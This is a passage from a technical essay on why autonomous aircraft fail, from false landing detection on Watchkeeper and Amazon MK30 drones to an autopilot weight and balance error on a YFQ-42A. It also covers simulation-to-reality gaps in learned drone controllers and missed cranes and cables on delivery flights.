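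The motion sensors may have been accurate. They measured real turbulence, and the rule classified it as contact with the ground. The aircraft was at 10 feet, so a rule that detected landings only from 1 metre down would have ignored the turbulence. However, a provision meant to help the aircraft land without its altimeters removed that height condition.

### Thirteen months of advice and meetings

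The Army resumed Watchkeeper flights on 18 March 2015. By then the manufacturers had written technical notes on the loss, officials had held a risk meeting, and the head of the Military Aviation Authority had issued formal safety advice. The recipients were not required to reply to that advice. At a follow-up meeting on 26 March, Thales presented guidance on the master override, recommending its use when flying another circuit could increase the risk to life. In June the company wrote a note on possible modifications.

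Despite all this, the software registered a landing in mid-air in the next accident. The public report on the first loss, *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016), came out on 12 August 2016, nine months after WK006 crashed.

The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) quotes Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, as saying that Thales had applied limits on cloud at the connect point at West Wales since 2013. Thales had not told the Army operators at Boscombe Down or the military official responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness about this useful restriction. The Army's documents called Watchkeeper an all-weather aircraft and included a procedure for landing it in low cloud.

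### WK006: the same false landing on three approaches

On 2 November 2015, an Army crew tried to land WK006 at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire with cloud below 100 feet and visibility of 200 metres. The ground radar that normally guides landings was out of order, so the aircraft used satellite and inertial navigation.

Cloud was known to set off false ground-proximity warnings, so the crew overrode these before the first approach, as instructed on their reference cards. The control they used was labelled "altitude deviation", because a known software error had swapped the names of the altitude-deviation and ground-proximity overrides. The panel found that without an override, the computer would have aborted every approach for ground proximity.

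Each time the aircraft reached the connect point, more than 300 feet up, its lasers reflected off the cloud just below, and the readings were all under a metre.

| Approach | Laser readings | What the computer registered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:38 | 0.53 m and 0.85 m | Window open, no touch | Automatic abort after the time limit |
| 15:42 | 0.25 m and 0.78 m | Touch, then bounce | Automatic abort after the time limit |
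| 15:49 | 0.34 m and 0.94 m | Touch, bounce, then on-ground | Abort overridden; crash |

After the second abort, the crew discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight and selected the master override. The "land status timeout" warning on their screens meant that the computer had opened a ground touch window but the aircraft had not then rolled along a runway. The warning's wording did not indicate a false height reading.

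Data recorded on the last approach show that the aircraft reached the connect point above its intended glide path and pitched down to meet it, at up to 12 degrees per second. This triggered a false ground touch 1.2 seconds after the connect point. The load on the aircraft was still light, so the computer registered a bounce. The 2.8-second limit expired, but the master override blocked the abort that would have reset the logic. Less than a second later, the load rose enough to end the "bounce", and the status latched to on-ground at 325 feet.

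The aircraft kept flying normally for another 57 seconds because the computer takes no post-landing action until the aircraft is 7 metres above the runway. On the way down, at 136 feet, the computer checked the lasers again, found that they disagreed with each other or with the satellite height, and rejected both lasers. But it kept the on-ground status, which it could not have reached without their false readings.

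At 7 metres, the computer began the manoeuvre to level off and found that the status was already on-ground. It moved the tail surfaces to push the nose down. The aircraft hit the runway about one and a half seconds later, with its nose 35 degrees below the horizon.

The crew could have stopped this with a manual abort, which still worked with the master override on and would have reset the status. But they had no clear reason to abort a descent that looked normal.

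### What the WK006 inquiry blamed

The panel named three direct causes: the cloud, the use of laser height at the connect point and the flawed software logic. It treated the master override as a contributory factor, although the aircraft had aborted its first two approaches and would probably have aborted again without the override. This ranking seems fair, since the protection that the override removed was needed only because the logic could register a landing at 325 feet.

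The laser altimeters were working, but their manufacturer gave them an effective range of 1 to 50 metres. The connect point was about 110 metres up, so a correct reading there was unlikely. The panel concluded that it was reasonable to switch the lasers on early to test them, but not to use their readings to open the window. The computer already had the information it needed to avoid the crash, because its barometric and satellite heights differed from the laser readings by more than 100 metres, but it did not compare them at that point.

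The panel also called the selection of the master override premature. The aircraft had hours of fuel left, and the crew did not ask the Met Office whether the cloud might clear. The captain reported feeling pressure to land within the crew's duty period despite knowing that plenty of it remained. The authorising officer had received no training specific to authorising Watchkeeper flights and did not put on a headset, which limited the discussion.

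Anyone there would have struggled to predict what the override would do. The aircraft's documents did not explain the landing logic in enough detail, and even the inquiry panel could read the software specification only under the supervision of Thales and its joint venture with Elbit, the Israeli company that owned it. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) recommended describing the logic fully in the documents, changing the software so that it could not register a landing in flight, and looking for every other way a false touch could occur.

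That search mattered because the two Watchkeepers had reached the same result in different ways. On WK031, the override helped open the window too high, and turbulence caused the movement. Cloud opened the window on WK006, where the movement came from the aircraft's own descent. Lowering the 20-metre window might have saved WK031 but would not have helped WK006. Garwood warned that flying with the flawed logic "still carries an undefined safety risk" unless someone could rule out other causes of a false touch.

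### The MK30 crashes: two drones in four minutes

The failure was simpler on 16 December 2024, when two MK30s shut down all six propellers in mid-air, at 217 and 183 feet. The first had dropped its package at a mock house on Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and was starting to land on an asphalt pad. The second shut down four minutes later.

A fall from 217 feet takes 3.7 seconds, ignoring air resistance. Watchkeeper's false status did no harm until the aircraft was close to the runway, but the MK30's software acted on its own false status immediately, and the drone needed its propellers to stay up.

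A Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal attributes the false landings to faulty lidar readings. Citing National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documents, Bloomberg reported that a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. It said the drones were flying through light rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day.

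The NTSB's record for one of the crashes, WPR25LA063, does not settle whether rain played a part. As reproduced by RecallCheck, it lists daylight and visual weather conditions, a category that depends on visibility and distance from cloud and can include light rain. The statement of probable cause mentions the improper altitude indication and the software update but not rain. Bloomberg may have relied on material in the investigation file that investigators left out of the final report, though neither outlet explains the difference.

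The software update is therefore better established as a cause than the rain. Two unrelated sensor failures within four minutes would be very unlikely, and the update could have caused both. Rain may have triggered the fault, but Amazon said early in 2025 that dust around its Phoenix site could also, in extremely rare cases, lead to inaccurate altitude data. The Federal Aviation Administration approved changes to the drone's altitude sensing that March.

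The previous model, the MK27, had lidar and two squat switches, which were metal prongs under the drone that pushed in on touchdown. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software confirmed a landing when two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. The reason is unclear, but it may be partly that the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, while the MK27 could land in customers' gardens.

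Amazon called Bloomberg's report "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. It said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models and met federal requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* also reports that the company said "multiple sensor inputs" now prevent such false readings from causing crashes.

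If the MK27's rule worked as Bloomberg's source described, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the propellers in any weather. Both switches would have been open at 217 feet, so only the lidar would have indicated a landing. Amazon is right, though, that nobody can be certain how a different drone would have behaved. Amazon declined to describe the new inputs, so it is hard to judge how well they match that protection. Several optical sensors would give less protection against rain or dust than a lidar and a switch.

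### The price of a stricter rule

Physical switches can also fail, and a rule that requires more evidence of a landing is more likely to miss a real one. The table compares four possible rules: a single lidar; agreement between two of three lidars; a mixed vote of one lidar and two switches, which is the MK27's reported rule; and the strictest, which requires the lidar and at least one switch.

| What happens | One lidar | Two of three lidars | Mixed vote | Lidar and a switch |
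|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the air, one lidar reads "ground" | **False landing** | Flying | Flying | Flying |
| In the air, every lidar reads "ground" | **False landing** | **False landing** | Flying | Flying |
| In the air, both switches stick closed | Flying | Flying | **False landing** | Flying |
| On the ground, one lidar reads "air" | **Missed landing** | Landed | Landed | **Missed landing** |
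| On the ground, neither switch closes | Landed | Landed | **Missed landing** | **Missed landing** |

Three lidars protect against one broken unit but not against cloud, dust or a bad update that affects them all. The mixed vote still works in those cases, but if mud jams both switches, they can outvote a correct lidar. Requiring both a lidar and a switch to indicate a landing prevents all three false landings in the table but misses both real ones.

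To illustrate the size of the trade-off, suppose that each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance per flight of reading "ground" in the air and the same chance of reading "air" after touchdown, and that all these faults are independent.

- With one sensor, the chance of a false landing is one in a thousand, and so is the chance of a missed landing.
- If two sensors must both read "ground", a false landing needs two faults, so its chance falls to one in a million. Either fault can now hide a real landing, so the chance of a missed landing rises to about two in a thousand.
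- If two of three sensors must agree, each kind of error has a chance of about three in a million.

Two-of-three voting appears to avoid the trade-off only because the example assumes independent faults. Designers can also require landing signals to persist before the software acts on them, so that it ignores brief false ones, but the wait uses runway. Watchkeeper approaches at about 55 knots, or 28 metres per second, so each extra second of confirmation uses about 28 metres of runway before the computer presses the nose wheel down for steering.

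The harm from an undetected landing depends on the aircraft and where it lands. A delivery drone that keeps its propellers turning for a few more seconds wastes some battery on a staffed asphalt pad, but in a garden it leaves exposed blades spinning near people and pets. If Watchkeeper doesn't detect that it has landed, it can automatically abort the landing and take off again. A later aircraft, WK050, crashed after failing to register a landing.

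Designers can reduce both errors by checking "landed" against measurements the aircraft already has. A satellite height of 110 metres is inconsistent with a parked aircraft, and so is a barometric height that is still falling. If the software kept checking instead of latching the first answer, it could also cancel a false landing detection before acting on it. The thresholds would need some slack because satellite height can be off by several metres and air pressure changes with the weather, but an error of 100 metres is easy to catch.

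A drone with propellers can also test whether it is on the ground by briefly reducing thrust. Suppose the software cuts thrust by a fifth for 0.3 seconds. If the drone is hovering, its accelerometers will measure a fifth less load, and it will drop about nine centimetres before the software restores full thrust. If it is resting on a firm surface, the load will stay the same because the ground will support the extra weight. Gusts and soft ground could obscure the result, so the software might need to repeat the test, but a drone at 217 feet has plenty of height to do so.

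## Wrong assumptions about the aircraft itself: weight, balance and simulated flight

The thrust test works only if the software has the right figures for how much thrust the propellers produce and how quickly they slow down. Every flight controller depends on figures like these, and they can be wrong even when every sensor on the aircraft is accurate.

A simple controller compares the angle of the nose with a target and moves the tail surface until the two match. Engineers must decide how far the surface should move for each degree of error. The right amount depends on the aircraft's mass, where that mass sits, and speed, because the force of the air on a surface grows with the square of the speed. If the correction is too weak, the aircraft wanders, and if it is too strong, the aircraft overshoots and swings back and forth.

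Some autopilots use the model more directly, through a method that engineers call inversion. The software starts from the motion the aircraft should make and calculates backwards to the command that would produce it. When the nose moves up or down, the real aircraft obeys:

q̇ = (M + Bδ) / I

Here q̇ is the pitch acceleration, M is the turning moment on the aircraft when the tail surface is centred, δ is the deflection of the tail surface, B is the moment that each degree of deflection adds, and I is the aircraft's resistance to rotation. The software solves this for δ with its own estimates:

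δ = (Î × q̇(wanted) − M̂) / B̂

If all three estimates are correct, the aircraft pitches as intended. If only M̂ is wrong, the aircraft also gets an unwanted pitch acceleration of (M − M̂)/I. The gyroscopes will measure the resulting rotation accurately and feedback can counter it, but engineers who trusted the model may have made the feedback too weak or too slow.

Mass and balance are easy figures to get wrong, because few aircraft measure them in flight. The software usually adds them up from a list of parts:

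centre of gravity = (sum of each mass × its position) / (total mass)

An outdated payload entry, or fuel assigned to the wrong tank, gives a precise answer that is wrong.

### The loss of a YFQ-42A

A YFQ-42A crashed at about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026 after taking off from a General Atomics-owned airport in the California desert. The aircraft was a total loss. Nobody was hurt, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), and the company paused its flights the same day.

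General Atomics and the US Air Force reviewed the crash together. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, and technical authorities approved the change. A company spokesman told Defense One that flights had resumed on 20 May, the day before the announcement (*General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*).

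*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) reports how David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft business, described the autopilot in June. The company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A used a new one, "more of a fighter autopilot", which had made about 43 flights. Trimble calls it a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. Alexander said it automatically limited commands to protect the aircraft and scaled them with speed.

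A fighter's autopilot has to calculate the lift needed for a turn of a given sharpness, which is proportional to the aircraft's mass. If the mass stored in the software is 3,000 kg but the actual mass is 3,300 kg, the lift calculated for a 5 g turn produces only about 4.5 g. The actual stalling speed is also about 5% higher than the calculated one, which matters most just after takeoff, when the aircraft is slow and close to the ground. An autopilot for gentle flight needs these figures too, but it rarely operates near the limits they set.

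It is unknown whether the YFQ-42A crashed in this way. In its statements, the company does not give the size or direction of the error or describe how the aircraft moved before it hit the ground. Nor does it explain what the engineers changed, or why ground tests and earlier flights had missed the fault. The wording of the finding is also ambiguous. The autopilot may have calculated the weight and balance wrongly, or it may have had the right figures and calculated the wrong commands from them. Better checks before flight would be needed to catch a wrong payload entry, but a wrong formula would call for better software tests.

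Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Defense One that the response to the crash supported the service's policy of accepting risk in testing to reduce it in operations. That is a fair defence when the aircraft is empty and over a desert, but it would be stronger if the public record showed that the fault could only have been found in flight.

### How an error in balance makes an aircraft unstable

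The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe the YFQ-42A.

Engineers often give positions along a wing as a percentage of its *chord*, the distance from its front edge to its back edge. The *neutral point* is where the extra lift acts when a gust raises the nose. If the centre of gravity is ahead of the neutral point, the extra lift pushes up behind the balance point and brings the nose back down. If the centre of gravity is behind it, the same lift pushes the nose up further. The distance between them is the stability margin:

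margin = neutral point − centre of gravity

Suppose an aircraft has a mass of 3,000 kg and a chord of 1.43 metres, and each extra degree of nose-up angle adds 3,000 newtons of lift. Its software stores a centre of gravity that is 0.10 metres, or 7% of the chord, too far forward.

| | In the software | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral point | 40% of chord | 40% of chord |
| Centre of gravity | 35% of chord | 42% of chord |
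| Stability margin | +5% | −2% |
| Effect of a gust that raises the nose by 1 degree | About 215 N·m, nose down | About 86 N·m, nose up |

The software's model predicts that the aircraft's nose will come down by itself after a gust, but it actually keeps rising. If the aircraft's resistance to rotation is 12,000 kg·m² and we ignore air damping, the deviation doubles roughly every second until the controls stop it.

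An aircraft with a negative static margin is unstable, but it can still fly if its computers make constant small corrections. Designers have made fighters such as the F-16 unstable on purpose because an unstable aircraft turns more readily. The danger comes from flying an unstable aircraft with a controller tuned for a stable one.

The error also leaves the aircraft out of balance in smooth air. The autopilot sets the tail to balance the weight around the stored centre of gravity, but the weight acts 0.10 metres further back:

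3,000 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.10 m = 2,940 N·m

A 30 kg load hanging 10 metres behind the balance point would produce that moment. With the same resistance to rotation, it would raise the nose about 7 degrees in the first second if nothing opposed it. A controller that adds up past errors can cancel a steady moment like this by holding the tail at a new angle. But at half the speed, the tail has to move four times as far to cancel the same moment, so the correction is hardest just after takeoff.

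Scales under the wheels could expose this error before the flight. If the nose wheel of the 3,000 kg aircraft in the example is 4 metres ahead of the main wheels, moving the centre of gravity back by 10 centimetres takes 75 kg off the nose wheel. Scales cannot detect changes during flight. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a YFQ-42A had launched an AIM-120 from its internal bay, after earlier flights had carried inert missiles to check the aircraft's handling. An AIM-120 weighs around 160 kg. If the example aircraft released one from a point 1 metre ahead of its centre of gravity, the centre of gravity would move back by almost 6 centimetres.

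### Controllers that learn in simulation

Engineers can correct a wrong mass in a conventional autopilot by replacing the number, but a learned controller may not contain a separate number for mass. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for the results and adjusts a neural network to score higher. The trained network, called a *policy*, turns a state estimate into commands. Its assumptions about the aircraft come from the simulator and are spread across thousands of numerical weights.

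The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance or safety when software developed in simulation runs on a real aircraft in a real environment. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey of very small drones, calls it a primary cause of failure for learned controllers.

Delay is one reason. The survey notes that simulators often let motors respond instantly, while tests on real miniature drones found a motor time constant of about 0.15 seconds, which is the time a motor takes to complete 63% of a change in speed. If a policy reverses its command every 20 milliseconds, the motor completes only about 12% of each change before the next command arrives. Sensing and computing add further delays.

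Airflow is harder to simulate than motors, especially at high speed, when simple formulas no longer describe the air around a drone's body and propellers. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a racing drone, Swift, whose simulator included a battery because the same motor command produces a different speed as the voltage falls. Real sensors add noise, and fast flight blurs camera images, so a policy trained on perfect state data has to rely on estimates that jump and drift.

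Learning can make these errors worse because it favours whatever the simulator rewards, including manoeuvres that a simulator error makes look faster than they are. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) describes a likely case. A policy trained with simplified drone dynamics performed badly once the simulation included effects such as motor delay. It had probably learned to switch its commands between extremes, which works well if motors respond instantly but is impossible with real ones. A policy trained with the delays performed best. Both tests took place in simulation, so they isolate the effect of the dynamics but do not show how either policy would fly a real drone.

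A crude model of the aircraft usually makes a conventional controller fly a little worse than it should, but a learned controller's whole technique may depend on the model's errors.

### Training on many slightly different aircraft

One remedy is to vary the simulator during training, a method called *domain randomisation*. Each practice flight uses a different simulated drone, perhaps a heavier one with weaker motors or more drag. The policy cannot specialise in any one version, so training favours behaviour that works across the whole range, and the real drone may fall within that range.

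*AirDreamer* (2026) trains navigation policies for several kinds of drone while varying their mass, resistance to rotation, thrust-to-weight ratio and drag. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) gives each practice flight a delay of 30 to 40 milliseconds, changes the thrust by up to 10% at every step and shifts the gap's corners in the image by up to 10 pixels. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies drag by 50% either way. It also averages the policy's commands over 80 milliseconds so that the simulated drone responds as sluggishly as a real one.

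If the range of random variation in the simulator is too narrow, the real aircraft may fall outside it, but if it is too wide, the policy has to fly cautiously enough for drones that will never exist. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) therefore measured the delays of the real drone first, put them into the simulator and kept the random variation modest.

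*How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) takes a similar approach with a palm-sized research drone. After measuring the drone's properties, the researchers found that variation of 10–20% was enough for learned controllers to fly the real one. The paper also gives a quick way to remeasure resistance to rotation after someone adds or removes a payload. Random variation in mass can make a policy tolerate a changed payload, but only within the range chosen in advance.

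Randomisation also cannot add an effect that the simulator lacks, because it only changes the size of effects already there. If the simulated motors respond instantly, varying their strength by 50% will not teach a policy to handle delay.

### Swift: correcting the simulator with 50 seconds of flight

Kaufmann and colleagues did not vary Swift's dynamics at all. They corrected the simulator with data from the real drone, in four steps:

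1. They trained a policy in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. They flew it on the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. Cameras around the hall tracked the drone's true position, and the policy used that instead of the drone's own estimate.
3. They compared the flights with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own state estimates, and built models of both sets of errors.
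4. They added the error models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

Errors in the dynamics were mostly repeatable, with the same speed and thrust producing roughly the same discrepancy. For each simulated moment, the software therefore looked up the five most similar moments in the flight data and used them to correct the acceleration. Errors in the state estimate were more random, so the team used a statistical model to generate new sequences of drift resembling the recorded ones. The policy could then train with realistic errors in x̂.

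The researchers tested these corrections in simulation by comparing Swift's policy with one trained in an idealised simulator, one trained with randomisation, and a conventional controller following the fastest possible path. All four completed the course under ideal conditions. With realistic airflow or estimation errors, only Swift's policy completed a lap.

Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that Swift's policy, unlike the others, had the benefit of real data. When they then gave every method the same model of estimation errors, all of them got further round the track, but only Swift's policy completed it reliably.

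In 2022 Swift raced three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates. The humans had a week to practise, and their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and power.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with a gate, four from colliding with its opponent, and only two from being slower.

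The result shows that 50 seconds of data can close most of the gap for one drone on one track. It is weaker evidence for other aircraft or settings, because the corrections came from the hall where Swift raced. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the perception system can fail if the surroundings look different from those in training. The method also requires flying the uncorrected policy first. A crash during that flight does little harm with a small drone, but the flight is the dangerous part for a full-size jet. The X-62A, a converted F-16 that has flown dogfights under learned control, carries safety pilots.

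### MonoRace and the races since Swift

In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology won a drone race in Abu Dhabi whose organisers banned outside tracking systems and precise measurement of the track. The team's drone had one camera and an inertial unit. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that it beat three human world champions in knockout rounds and reached 28 metres per second. It finished its first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while its opponents failed to finish. The official results list no finishing time for either drone in the final. *Science Robotics* published the research in October 2026 (DeGeurin, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, 2026).

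The Delft team relied on randomisation, varying most properties of the simulated drone by 40–50%. This seems to contradict Kaufmann and colleagues, whose randomised policy could not finish a lap. The results probably differ because Kaufmann's simulator added random variation to idealised dynamics, while the Delft simulator already included the main effects of motors and airflow.

The Delft team trained several policies and found that the faster ones were less reliable. The most cautious policy completed the track in about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88% of its 43 flights, although development and hardware problems caused most of its mishaps. The policy that flew the final could finish in about 16 seconds and had trained with only 15–20% variation in some properties, including those that govern thrust. The team also changed its scoring rules, so the narrower range may not explain all the extra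 speed.

Real finishing times closely matched the simulated averages, but simulated crash rates predicted real ones less well. Bahnam and colleagues attribute this to how the simulator treated errors in the camera-based state estimate, which sometimes caused real crashes. The policy was trained as if this estimate were always exact, and varying the dynamics widely during training did not protect it from these errors.

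The drone's stored camera angles could also become wrong between flights, because the camera sat on a flexible mount that a crash or repair could shift. An error of 2 degrees misplaces a gate 10 metres away by 35 centimetres, and the openings were only 1.5 metres wide. After a repair, the team flew the track with one of the safer policies. Software then calculated where each gate should have appeared in the recorded images and adjusted the stored angles until the predicted and real gates overlapped best. In a test with an error of 2 degrees in each angle, the adjusted angles came within about 1 degree of a separate calibration. The method needed no outside tracking because the team knew the size and position of every gate.

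An accurate model of the aircraft can protect it from false measurements. Hard turns and vibration pushed the drone's accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and the resulting errors caused several crashes. The team's software compared each reading with the acceleration predicted by its drone model, and used the prediction when the two differed too much. The policy that won the time trial crashed on two of four flights without this correction and on none of three with it. Seven flights are too few to measure the benefit, but recordings from a crash show that the corrected estimate followed the drone's path into the gate while the uncorrected one drifted away from it. The correction depends on the model's accuracy. If the stored mass were 10% too low, the predicted acceleration from thrust would be 11% too high.

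Human pilot MinChan Kim won the next championship final in January 2026, beating an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four. Dajani described the race in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026), an article for the institute. The drone was fast enough, with a best lap of 12.032 seconds in a separate speed contest, according to Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency. It lost the deciding heat when it clipped a gate and could not recover.

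Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera and that air disturbed by a nearby drone could affect the sensors enough to cause a loss of control. The team had included disturbances in training, but Al Shehhi said that some problems appeared only after a real flight.

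## Missed obstacles and misread scenes

The Delft racing team knew the size and position of every gate on its track, but a delivery drone flies over streets that change from hour to hour. Its picture of the surroundings, ê, comes from maps stored before the flight and objects its sensors detect on the way.

A stored map covers the whole route and works in fog or darkness, but it describes the world as it was at the last survey. It is also misleading when the aircraft has its own position wrong, for instance because of spoofing. Live sensing is up to date, but it has a short range and can miss objects that are thin, unfamiliar or featureless. Combining the two helps when they miss different objects. A new office block, for example, may be missing from the map but is hard for a camera to miss. The dangerous obstacles are those that are both new and hard to detect, because both sources can miss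 them.

An empty space on a map can mean that someone checked and found nothing, or that nobody checked. Simple planning software treats both as clear. Even a careful check loses value with age. If new obstacles appear along a route at an average rate λ, the chance that at least one has appeared in the time t since the last check is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose a crane goes up near a given route once every 1,000 hours. Three hours after a check, the chance that a new crane is near the route is about 0.3%. *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. If each flight had a 0.3% chance, about 18 a day would have an unmapped crane near their route, and live sensing would have to detect every crane that stood in the way.

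### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt, but a battery caught fire and both drones suffered substantial damage. The NTSB's account, which the independent index NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, gives this sequence:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | The crane arrives at the work site |
| About 6:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area and find no obstructions |
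| 7:30–8:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 9:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 9:49:03 | The first drone's data stop, about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 9:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
| 9:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends, about 160 feet east of the crane |

The morning scan was probably accurate, since the crane was not yet up. Amazon's crews scanned from rooftops each morning and again around midday, so the crane would have gone unrecorded for about four hours. An obstacle that went up just after the midday scan could have stayed off the record until the next morning. Crews also cannot closely inspect the whole area from a roof. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision for Environmental Assessment* (2026), the US aviation regulator's review of Amazon's plans for Detroit, gives the MK30 a range of 7.5 miles and a potential operating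 area of 174 square miles.

The drones' planned altitude was about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated the top of the crane at 197.3 feet, a gap of less than three feet even if both figures were exact. The operator put the impacts lower, at 150 to 165 feet, although the first drone's last recorded altitude was about 200 feet. Either the operator's estimate is off or the drone descended after that reading.

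According to NTSB Reports, the second drone dropped from 200 feet to 60 feet in the last four seconds of its data. FLYING notes that it is unclear whether the drop came before the impact. The drone was more likely falling after the collision than trying to fly under the boom. It had been flying east and its data end on the far side of the crane, and a free fall over that distance would take about three seconds.

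Amazon says the MK30 can "detect and stay away from obstacles in the air and on the ground", as quoted in CNBC's *Amazon faces FAA probe after delivery drone snaps internet cable in Texas* (2025). Daylight, calm wind and ten miles of visibility should have helped that morning. The NTSB's factual account mentions no avoiding manoeuvre and does not list what the sensors detected. The software may have missed the boom, detected it too late or classified it as harmless.

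Finding it in time is harder than it looks from the ground. At its top cruise speed of 73 mph, the MK30 covers 33 metres a second. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 3 metres per second squared needs about 3.7 seconds to move 20 metres out of the way, and it travels 120 metres in that time. If its camera spreads 1,000 pixels across a 90-degree view, a boom 1.5 metres wide is only about six pixels across at that distance. (The acceleration and the camera are illustrative.)

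The second collision is harder to excuse than the first. The second drone departed along a similar path more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended. An unexplained loss of contact can indicate a hazard on the route, and a rule holding later flights until someone had investigated would have saved the second drone, even with the same cameras. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quoted by FLYING, argued that the two crashes seemed to point to "a systemic problem". That seems right, since two drones with the same route information and perception software are likely to make the same mistake. In a bigger operation, a slow reaction would put more drones at risk. The FAA assessed up to 1,000 deliveries a day from each of four sites around Detroit, or about one a minute, so seven more drones could leave a site in seven minutes, though not all in the same direction.

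Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the crashes and resumed them a day later, following an internal review, according to Shepardson's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (2025). DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions* describes the main change as "enhanced visual landscape inspections". More inspections shorten the time a crane can go unrecorded, but the drone depends just as much on its own sensors to detect anything that goes up between inspections. In late August 2026 the NTSB Reports index still listed both cases as factual reports, with no probable cause.

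### Cables over the garden

Seven weeks after the crane strikes, on 18 November 2025, an MK30 dropped a package in a garden in Waco, Texas, and hit an internet cable while climbing away. CNBC viewed a video in which one of the drone's six propellers tangles in the line and cuts it. The motors then appear to shut off, and the drone comes down with its propellers turning slowly in the airflow. Amazon described the descent as a "safe contingent landing", the MK30's procedure for landing when something unexpected happens. The company called the obstacle a "thin, overhead internet cable", according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*.

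The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB did not. An NTSB spokesperson told FLYING that the strike was a "non-action event". In its statement, Amazon apologized and addressed the cable's repair but did not mention any change to the drone.

A similar accident happened a year later, on 20 November 2026, in Huntington Woods, Michigan. According to an FAA notice cited by Gil, an MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage while climbing and became tangled in power lines. The customer, Jim Brennan, said the cable knocked off a propeller. He had noticed the cable before the drone moved. "All of a sudden I realized it's under a wire", he said in an interview quoted in *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026). On 25 November the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate. By 2 December, Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion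 Plans* reported that the FAA and the NTSB were both investigating.

Both drones had descended past the cable safely and hit it while leaving. According to the FAA, the MK30 climbs vertically after it drops its package. If a vertical descent misses a wire, a climb along the same line should miss it too, so either the drone or the wire probably moved in between. A gust or the wash from the propellers could have shifted either one. Amazon advises customers to keep about 10 feet of open space for deliveries, but a clear patch of lawn can still have a cable above it.

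Cables are hard for every common sensor to detect. With the illustrative camera above, each pixel covers 2 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres, so a cable 1 centimetre thick fills only half a pixel's width. Two cameras side by side can measure an object's distance from how far it shifts between their images. But a cable looks the same all along its length, so if it runs parallel to the line between the cameras, the software cannot match points on it between the two images. A lidar sends out separate beams, and most pass above or below the cable.

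Software can even detect a cable and then erase it. Many robots divide the air around them into cells and keep a running score for each one. A laser return from inside a cell raises the score, and a beam that passes through the cell lowers it. The probability that the cell contains something is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose each return adds 0.85 to a cell's score and each beam that passes through subtracts 0.4. A 1-centimetre cable across a 20-centimetre cell blocks roughly one beam in twenty. After twenty beams, the score is 0.85 − 19 × 0.4 = −6.75, which makes p about 0.1%. The laser has hit the cable, but the software treats the cell as almost certainly empty, and every further scan lowers p. The rule works well for walls and trees, which fill their cells.

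Designers can give a single return much more weight, so that later misses cannot cancel it. The drone would then also avoid raindrops, insects and dust, and abandon more deliveries. These numbers do not describe the MK30, but any drone that delivers to gardens has to balance the risk of missing wires against the risk of reacting to harmless objects.

### Ingenuity's last flight

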